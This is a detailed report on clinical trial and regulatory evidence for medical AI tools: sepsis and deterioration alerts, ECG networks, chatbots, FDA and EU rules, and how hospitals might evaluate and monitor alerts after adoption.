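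The first two numbers depend on assumptions about how often small adenomas turn into cancer, and a confidence interval calculated from the trials would not capture the uncertainty in those assumptions. Researchers would have to follow roughly 100,000 people in each group for ten years to check the numbers directly. If doctors lose skill as they get used to the software, as discussed earlier, that would reduce the benefit further.

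In 2025, three expert panels looked at largely the same evidence and reached different conclusions. A panel convened by the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation.

The disagreement is mostly about values. In the simulation, about 58 more people have extra colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. Each one takes a day of preparation and recovery and carries a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel. Someone should favour the software if they would accept extra follow-up for 100 people to prevent one cancer, but not if they would accept it for only 30. Setting a threshold NNT requires this judgement, and another trial of adenoma detection would not settle it.

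### Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Some of the most striking claims about AI and survival come from studies of hospital alerts, and most of those studies were not randomised.

Five American hospitals introduced TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert. In 2022, its developers published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, and researchers there compared deaths before and after its introduction.

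The third study, announced in 2026 in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, from the same company as the sepsis model that did badly in Michigan. When a patient's score reached the highest-risk category, the software notified a rapid response team of critical care specialists.

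| Study | Comparison | Fewer deaths per 100 patients | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Alert confirmed within three hours or not | 3.3 (1.7 to 5.1) | 30 (20 to 59) |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | 1.9 (0.3 to 3.5) | 53 (29 to 333) |
| RWJBarnabas | Before and after | About 3.3 | About 30 |

The raw death rate at RWJBarnabas fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The table uses the smaller, adjusted result, an 18% reduction in the odds of death, which would lower a 23.1% death rate to about 19.8%.

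These NNTs would be excellent if the alerts had caused the differences. But every patient in the TREWS study had an alert, and the study compares those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians did not. A clinician may respond slowly because the ward is overwhelmed or because the patient's illness is hard to recognise, and either could raise the risk of death by itself. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but they could use only what the records contained.

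At RWJBarnabas, the share of high-risk patients seen by a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. If the extra visits explained the whole benefit, fewer than four would have been needed to prevent each death. That would be remarkably few, particularly as transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts. The group of high-risk patients may also have changed. If nurses began measuring vital signs more often, the software would have had more chances to detect brief abnormalities in patients who were not very ill.

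A study at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing patients over the same period. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes 2,740 patients on four units, where the software either sent its alerts to staff or withheld them. But four units are too few for a reliable comparison.

There used to be very little randomised evidence. A 2017 American trial tested a sepsis algorithm on 142 intensive-care patients. Six of 67 died with the algorithm and 16 of 75 without it, an NNT of 8 with an interval from 4 to about 115. Plana and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, and with so few deaths, the result could easily be far from the truth.

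The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, is much more convincing. Its software looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks at night, instead of relying on the vital signs themselves. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah, the software also ran silently for the control group.

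The risk of death was 36% lower on units where staff saw the warnings (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). If 2% of patients would otherwise die, the number needed to treat to prevent one death is about 140 (95% confidence interval 107 to 229). Patients also went home sooner. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, but since deaths fell, staff were probably moving patients who needed intensive care.

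The randomised trial found a larger relative benefit than the observational studies, which reported reductions of 17% to 19%. This is unusual, and a reason to want a second trial before relying on the exact figure. The earlier calculations for the invented hospital assumed 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions. CONCERN's estimate would mean about 70 fewer.

A simple alert may save lives without machine learning. In SCREEN, a trial in Saudi Arabia published in 2024, researchers introduced an electronic sepsis alert to 45 wards in random order and followed 60,055 patients. The alert used a score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). No trial has compared CONCERN with a simple alert like this one, so it is unclear how much of CONCERN's benefit comes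 from its algorithm and how much from prompting staff to look at the patient.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a quick, cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Neural networks can detect problems in it that doctors cannot see, including a heart that pumps weakly. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can then confirm the problem.

EAGLE, an American trial from 2021, tested such a network in 22,641 primary care patients. The researchers randomised clinical teams and counted new diagnoses of a weak heart within 90 days. The rate was 2.1% with the network and 1.6% without it. Ong and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.32 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.61), which works out at one more diagnosis for every 200 patients (about 105 to 790).

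The linked-evidence argument described earlier may not apply to EAGLE. Drugs for weak hearts are well established, but EAGLE looked for people without symptoms, and the drugs may help them less than the sicker patients in many of the drug trials. EAGLE was also too small to show whether the extra diagnoses saved lives. An increase of half a percentage point among roughly 11,000 patients is about 57 extra diagnoses. Even if treatment eventually saved one in ten of those people, it would prevent fewer than six deaths.

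Ong and colleagues pooled four trials of AI-read ECGs and found no significant increase in diagnoses of heart failure (risk ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14). The result depends heavily on one British trial of practices serving 1.55 million people, in which some practices received stethoscopes that record an ECG and analyse it with AI. New diagnoses were no more common in those practices than in the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Without that trial, the pooled risk ratio is 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.85).

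The British trial does not show that the software is inaccurate, because the researchers counted diagnoses among all registered patients, most of whom were never examined with the stethoscopes. After a year, most of the practices were using them rarely or not at all.

A Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues (2024) measured deaths. A neural network used a hospital patient's ECG to estimate the patient's risk of dying, and the system warned the doctor if the risk was high. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the group with the warning system died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the group without it. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

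The NNT is about 140, but the interval runs from 79 to roughly 2,400, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or almost none. Most of the reduction occurred in patients whose ECGs the network rated as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). A real effect should appear in this group, since doctors received no warnings about the other patients. Patients with high-risk ECGs also received more intensive care when their doctors had the warnings, which is a plausible explanation for the reduction. Because the result is so close to the conventional limit of significance, it needs confirming in another health system.

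### Language models

Trials of language models with real patients are recent, and most measure the conversation or the paperwork. Ong and colleagues include an American trial of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart muscle disease. In 46.7% of cases, specialists preferred the assessment that cardiologists wrote with AI, and in 32.7% they preferred the one written without it. The trial's main outcome was this preference, not whether patients received the right diagnosis or did better.

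*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomised patients to use PreA alone, with help from staff, or not at all, and analysed results for 2,069 of them.

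| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | None |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Value of the report, rated by specialists out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |

The published headline figure is a 28.7% reduction in consultation time. When reading time is included, specialists saved about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%. Patients spent more time in total, 6.7 minutes instead of 4.4, although some of the extra time may have replaced time in the waiting room.

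The specialists' ratings are less impressive than they look because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been more useful. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have influenced their ratings. There is also no established minimal clinically important difference, so it is unclear whether 0.55 points matters to patients.

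Shorter consultations are worth having in a crowded hospital if care is no worse. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in the diagnoses, tests or treatment recorded in the doctors' notes. This suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The trial did not measure patients' health, so it can't show whether they were equally well afterwards.

In a related Chinese trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,113 people who all consulted a chatbot called P&P Care. Half of them first watched short videos on how to use it. Despite its title, the trial tested the videos, so it cannot show whether the chatbot is better or worse than a doctor, or than nothing. The researchers had wanted a usual-care group, but there were too few primary care doctors, and those doctors were reluctant to have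 their consultations recorded.

The main outcome was each person's awareness of their own health needs, which assessors scored from the text of the conversation. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. People who had watched the videos also had longer conversations, about 1,500 words compared with 1,220. This may have raised their scores by giving them more opportunities to show what they knew, much as longer notes may have improved the ratings of care in Kenya.

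*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools studies of clinicians working with language models and describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. It recommends that future trials use a common set of outcomes that prioritises safety and errors. The Chinese trials would have been more useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot if they had also recorded missed diagnoses, repeat visits and hospital admissions, even if they were too small to give conclusive results.

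### Why some trials reached patient outcomes

The trials that found fewer deaths were much larger than most. The median trial in the review by Han and colleagues had 359 patients. If 4% of patients would die without the tool, the formula given earlier implies that a trial would need about 380 patients to reliably detect even a tool that prevented all of those deaths. The Taiwanese trial had more than 40 times as many patients as the median, and CONCERN had about 170 times as many. Trials this large are more feasible when they count deaths, because hospitals already record deaths and nobody has to judge whether one has occurred.

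They also studied people who were already ill. In a hospital, a warning can change treatment the same day, and many of the deaths it might prevent would occur within weeks. In screening, the benefit comes years later and to very few people. Even with more than 100,000 women, MASAI could not show whether interval cancers had fallen. Researchers who test screening tools measure detection largely because they have little choice, but those who test chatbots with hospital patients could follow the patients for a month.

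Ong and colleagues describe a Chinese trial of 21,603 stroke patients in which researchers randomised hospitals to use, or not to use, software that supports decisions about stroke care. New strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths within three months were 26% less common with the software (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). They combined this trial with two small ones of software that analyses heart scans. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 3.2% of patients with AI and 4.3% without it, so an estimated 91 patients would need to receive care with AI to prevent one event (interval 56 to 500). They rate the certainty of this combined evidence as low.

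A tool can't help patients if nobody acts on its output, even in a large trial of sick patients. Marwaha and Kvedar argue that a prediction has to trigger a suitable action, and that developers often choose the action arbitrarily or leave it to the clinician. Two trials listed by Ong and colleagues both aimed to get more people with an irregular heartbeat onto drugs that prevent clots, but their results differed. In an American trial, software searched the records of 1,727 primary care patients, and new prescriptions hardly changed. In a Taiwanese trial of 520 hospital patients, doctors received AI readings of ECGs, and patients were more likely to start the drugs (hazard ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.07). The settings and patients also differed, so the way the software delivered its output may not fully explain the different results.

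*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers state in advance how they expect a tool to help patients, and measure that step as well as the final outcome. In both CONCERN and the trial by Lin and colleagues, staff largely decided how to respond. Deaths fell in both, but neither trial shows exactly which staff actions another hospital would need to copy.

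## Deciding on adoption and checking that the benefit lasts

A hospital that hopes to repeat CONCERN's results has to choose a product and fit it into its own wards. Regulatory authorisation, which suppliers often cite, rarely depends on evidence that patients benefit.

### What authorisation establishes

Authorisation allows a company to sell a device for a stated use. In the United States, more than 96% of AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route. The company must show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that this route does not require prospective testing on people. A company can get software that reads scans cleared by showing, on stored images, that it is about as accurate as an older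 product. If nobody tested whether the older product helped patients, this comparison does not show that the new one does.

The public summaries of the 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023 mentioned prospective data for 53 (7.7%), a randomised trial for six and patient outcomes for three. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer count.

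| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by 5 December 2025 | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial judged on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had a main outcome such as diagnostic accuracy, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Four were retrospective.

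The 0.2% figure probably underestimates the share of devices that have ever been tested on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they would usually have missed a trial that a hospital started after the device went on sale. They also acknowledge that they had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may have equally little evidence. The figure is a better guide to the authorisation documents available to a buyer, which contain very little about patients.

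### What recalls can and cannot show

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

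A later study makes the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. But recalls were more common for products that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for hardware. After Ren and colleagues did, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical radiology device with hardware was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around the two estimates overlapped almost completely.

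Recalls are a poor measure of benefit. Companies recall products that malfunction or mislead their users, so a tool that works as described but helps nobody can stay on sale indefinitely.

### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying on the recommendation itself. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

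The January 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. Software that gave a single recommendation used to count as a device. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the FDA does not define. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the guidance no longer strictly rules out risk scores.

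The regulatory status of the invented alert is less clear. The National Law Review reports that the FDA no longer cites time-critical decisions as a reason for treating software as a device. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that software predicting long-term heart risk from established data can be exempt, while software predicting imminent events is a device. An alert for deterioration during a hospital stay would therefore probably need authorisation. Buyers should ask whether a tool has it, because hospitals have often used such tools without it. The original Epic Sepsis Model, for example, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

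Other American rules are unfinished. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). Its guidance meant to cover AI devices from design to daily use has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finalise this draft within 12 months and to draft separate guidance on generative AI.

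In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have a certificate from an outside body. Unlike American rules, it has no exemption for decision support that a clinician can check. Companies must evaluate the clinical evidence, but for most software this evidence does not have to include a randomised trial.

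The EU's AI Act adds duties such as ensuring data quality, keeping records and providing for human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, with later amendments. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* shows that the British and American regulators were still working on rules for generative AI in October 2026.

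| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US guidance on decision-support software | Final since January 2026 |
| US guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final since August 2025 |
| US guidance on the whole life of an AI device | Draft since January 2025 |
| US approach to generative AI | Discussion paper; comments closed 19 October 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force |
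| EU AI Act duties for AI in medical devices | Postponed to August 2028 |
| British monitoring rules for manufacturers | In force since June 2025 |

### What health-technology assessors ask

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a product. Health-technology assessors advise health services on whether to pay for it, so they compare it with current care and assess its cost. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its evidence standards for digital tools are stricter for tools that pose more risk to patients. For tools that guide diagnosis or treatment, NICE looks for evidence of benefit in a setting like the one where the NHS would use them.

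ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), a guide that a NICE employee helped to lead, calls for a clinical study with "a relevant comparator and a meaningful endpoint", an economic evaluation, and monitoring after adoption.

The usual economic measure is the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. At £300 per response, the invented alert costs £2,100 more than it saves for each deterioration prevented. If preventing one deterioration gains 0.2 QALYs on average, the cost is £10,500 per QALY. An assessor would question the savings, because the hospital's spending does not fall by £4,200 if another patient immediately takes the intensive-care bed. Without that saving, the cost is £31,500 per QALY, before counting any benefit to the other patient.

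NICE can also recommend a tool for a limited period while hospitals collect more evidence. In January 2025 it did this for four AI products that look for broken bones on X-rays. This makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision, which usually requires a comparison group.

### A procedure for buyers

Suppose a supplier tells the invented hospital that its alert "saves one in five of the patients it identifies". The hospital should first rewrite this as a testable claim. For example, the claim could be that for every 10,000 admissions, showing ward staff no more than 1,260 alerts will lead to at least 42 fewer patients deteriorating than under the wards' present care. This specifies the users, the patients, the comparison, the outcome and the smallest worthwhile benefit.

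The hospital should then check whether the supplier's evidence comes from patients like its own. It needs to know how common deterioration was in the study and which patients the study excluded. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of trials of cardiovascular devices excluded pregnant women, and that trials in every field almost always excluded children. If the alert's study excluded pregnant women, a hospital with a large maternity unit might have to limit the alert to other wards.

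The next figure to check is the number needed to treat (NNT), along with the outcome, comparator and period it applies to. If the supplier has only an NNT for errors in the notes, as in the first study of AI Consult, nobody yet knows the NNT for patient outcomes. If the supplier cites CONCERN but sells a different product, the trial is evidence that alerts can save lives, but the hospital still has to find out whether the supplier's product does.

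A silent trial then shows whether at least 42 of the 300 correctly flagged patients could have benefited from an earlier response.

If the alert passes, the hospital can show it on a few randomly chosen wards and compare them with the rest. A single hospital is unlikely to have enough patients to detect a drop in deteriorations. It can still compare how quickly treatment starts and how often nurses check patients who have no alert, and it can pool its results with those of other hospitals that follow the same plan.

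The hospital should agree on its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a success to defend. With 10,000 admissions a year, it should expect about 97 alerts every four weeks. If only chance affects the count, it would almost always fall between 67 and 126.

| What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 67 or more than 126 alerts in four weeks | Checks the data feed and the mix of patients |
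| Staff answer clearly fewer than 70% of alerts | Changes the design or staffing, then withdraws the alert if that fails |
| The alert contributes to a serious harm | Switches it off while it investigates |
| The supplier changes the model | Runs the new version silently first |
| A trial rules out a benefit as large as 42 per 10,000 | Withdraws the alert |

The hospital can follow these rules only if its contract allows it to. The contract should guarantee advance notice of updates, access to the record of every alert, the right to withhold some alerts at random, and the right to leave without paying for the remaining years.

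### Why a successful alert looks less accurate

A model's accuracy can drift after launch because patients, treatments or record-keeping change. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has warned that drift can affect patients' outcomes. Methods for tracking drift are still unsettled. In September 2025 the FDA asked for suggestions, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

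A supplier may have built its product on another company's language model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover this underlying model too. A hospital can check for changes by running the same test cases every month. If the answers change noticeably more than they normally vary from run to run, something in the system has changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced an update.

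The main difficulty with alerts is that staff try to prevent the events the model predicts. The table shows what the invented hospital would record per 10,000 admissions if the model never changed.

| | Staff prevent none | Staff prevent 60 | Staff prevent 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 | 240 | 150 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured PPV | 24% | 19% | 12% |
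| Measured sensitivity | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The hospital could not tell from these figures alone whether its staff were saving patients. The middle column would look the same if staff had prevented nothing, but fewer patients had been at risk and the model had become slightly worse at finding them.

A model retrained on these records would learn that patients with certain warning signs usually recover, but not that they recovered because staff responded to the alert. It would then give these patients lower risk estimates and might stop flagging them.

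One remedy is to withhold a random 10% of alerts. Per 10,000 admissions, staff would then see no alert for 126 flagged patients, of whom about 30 (23.8%) would deteriorate. They would see alerts for the other 1,134, of whom about 216 (19.0%) would deteriorate. The 23.8% is the model's PPV without the effect of the alerts, and the 4.8-percentage-point difference is the benefit of showing them.

With one year of data from one hospital, the 95% confidence interval for the first percentage would run from about 16% to 31%, which is too wide to detect much drift. If ten hospitals pooled a year's data, the interval could narrow to 21% to 26%. The pooled data would also give an estimate of the benefit, 4.8 points with an interval from 2.3 to 7.2.

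Withholding alerts here leads to about six deteriorations per 10,000 admissions that staff would otherwise have prevented. That harm is easier to justify while the benefit is in doubt than after a trial has found fewer deaths. Comparing patients whose alerts are shown with those whose alerts are withheld can also exaggerate the benefit. If nurses have come to rely on the alert, they may give a patient whose alert is withheld less attention than they would have before the hospital bought it.

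A hospital that is confident in its alert could withhold only the alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful. It could also give every patient an alert system but randomise between the old version and a new one. Doctors can review the notes of flagged patients who stayed well and judge whether treatment prevented a deterioration, though they will often disagree. Some warning signs do not depend on treatment, such as a blood test that suddenly goes missing from the model's inputs.

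### Whether every new version needs a trial

Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how much evidence a fast-changing tool should have before hospitals use it. Those who want a trial of every tool argue that results apply only to the version and workflow tested. The widely varying results for the original Epic Sepsis Model support this concern.

Taken strictly, though, the argument also undermines trials. If no result carries over to a new version or another hospital, a successful trial becomes irrelevant at the next update, even at the hospital that ran it. The practical question is which changes matter. If a new version of an alert flags 95% of the same patients at the same moments, its effect is unlikely to differ much, and a silent comparison can measure that overlap in weeks. A silent comparison reveals less about a language model, because a change in its wording may affect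 whether clinicians follow its advice.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged evidence. Developers would test a tool on varied past data before clearance, then on at least 500 patients in real use around the time of clearance, and then in trials that measure patient outcomes in at least 2,000 patients. The order is sensible, but 2,000 patients is far too few for many tools. With 1,000 patients per group and a deterioration rate of 4%, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the tool cut the rate to about 1.9%. The invented alert is expected to cut it to 3.4%, and a trial would need about 31,000 patients in total to have the same chance of detecting that. A 2,000-patient minimum would therefore produce many inconclusive trials, which companies could cite as evidence of no harm and critics as evidence of no benefit.

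Staging also needs a deadline. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to pay for a trial that might fail. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This would give companies a reason to collect the data, though hospitals could lose a useful tool because its maker ran out of money.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency is asking whether to make a different exchange, accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is also considering a "competency-based" assessment, modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by some form of clinical confirmation.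 This could be a prospective study or a retrospective test on real patients' data. Lenz adds that the FDA has allowed for the trade-off between uncertainty and monitoring in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Supporters of earlier adoption argue that delay harms patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among other businesses, warns in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, concede that a version of a tool may be obsolete before its trial ends. Jacob, Brasier and colleagues call for faster and more flexible assessment for the same reason in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice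 varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The argument against delaying adoption is only as strong as the evidence that the tool works. Computer-aided detection did not make mammography more accurate, and Prism increased hospital admissions. Monitoring that tracks faults and accuracy without a comparison group could have missed both problems. Closer monitoring after sale therefore justifies accepting less evidence beforehand only if it measures benefit to patients.

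Randomising within ordinary care can do that, and for hospital alerts it need not be slow. The trial of flagged patients described earlier needs 18,400 admissions, which ten hospitals with 10,000 admissions a year each would reach in about ten weeks. Withholding the alert from half the flagged patients would mean about 55 deteriorations that staff could have prevented, if the alert works. If it does not work and the hospitals adopt it without a trial, nobody will find out, and staff will spend 8,400 hours a year answering alerts that do not help patients.

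The hospitals can then keep randomising a small share of alerts as new versions arrive. Frequent updates leave less data on each version, so the hospitals may learn the average effect of a regularly updated alert more precisely than the effect of any one version. A hospital deciding whether to renew its contract needs that average most.

Companies can make it easier to check that a tool's benefit lasts by planning their updates. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) describes the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans. Under such a plan, a company agrees with the agency in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them, and does not need a new authorisation for each one. A plan could include a randomised comparison of the old and new versions whenever an update might change what clinicians do.

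Hospitals that build their own models may need different rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These centres are well placed to run randomised trials of their models because they control both the software and the wards.

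Quick trials are not possible when the benefit takes years to appear, as it does in breast screening. By the time a trial has measured deaths, the software it tested will no longer be on sale. A screening service therefore has more reason to adopt a tool on good evidence from surrogate outcomes than to wait, provided that it introduces the tool region by region in random order and keeps following the women screened with and without it.
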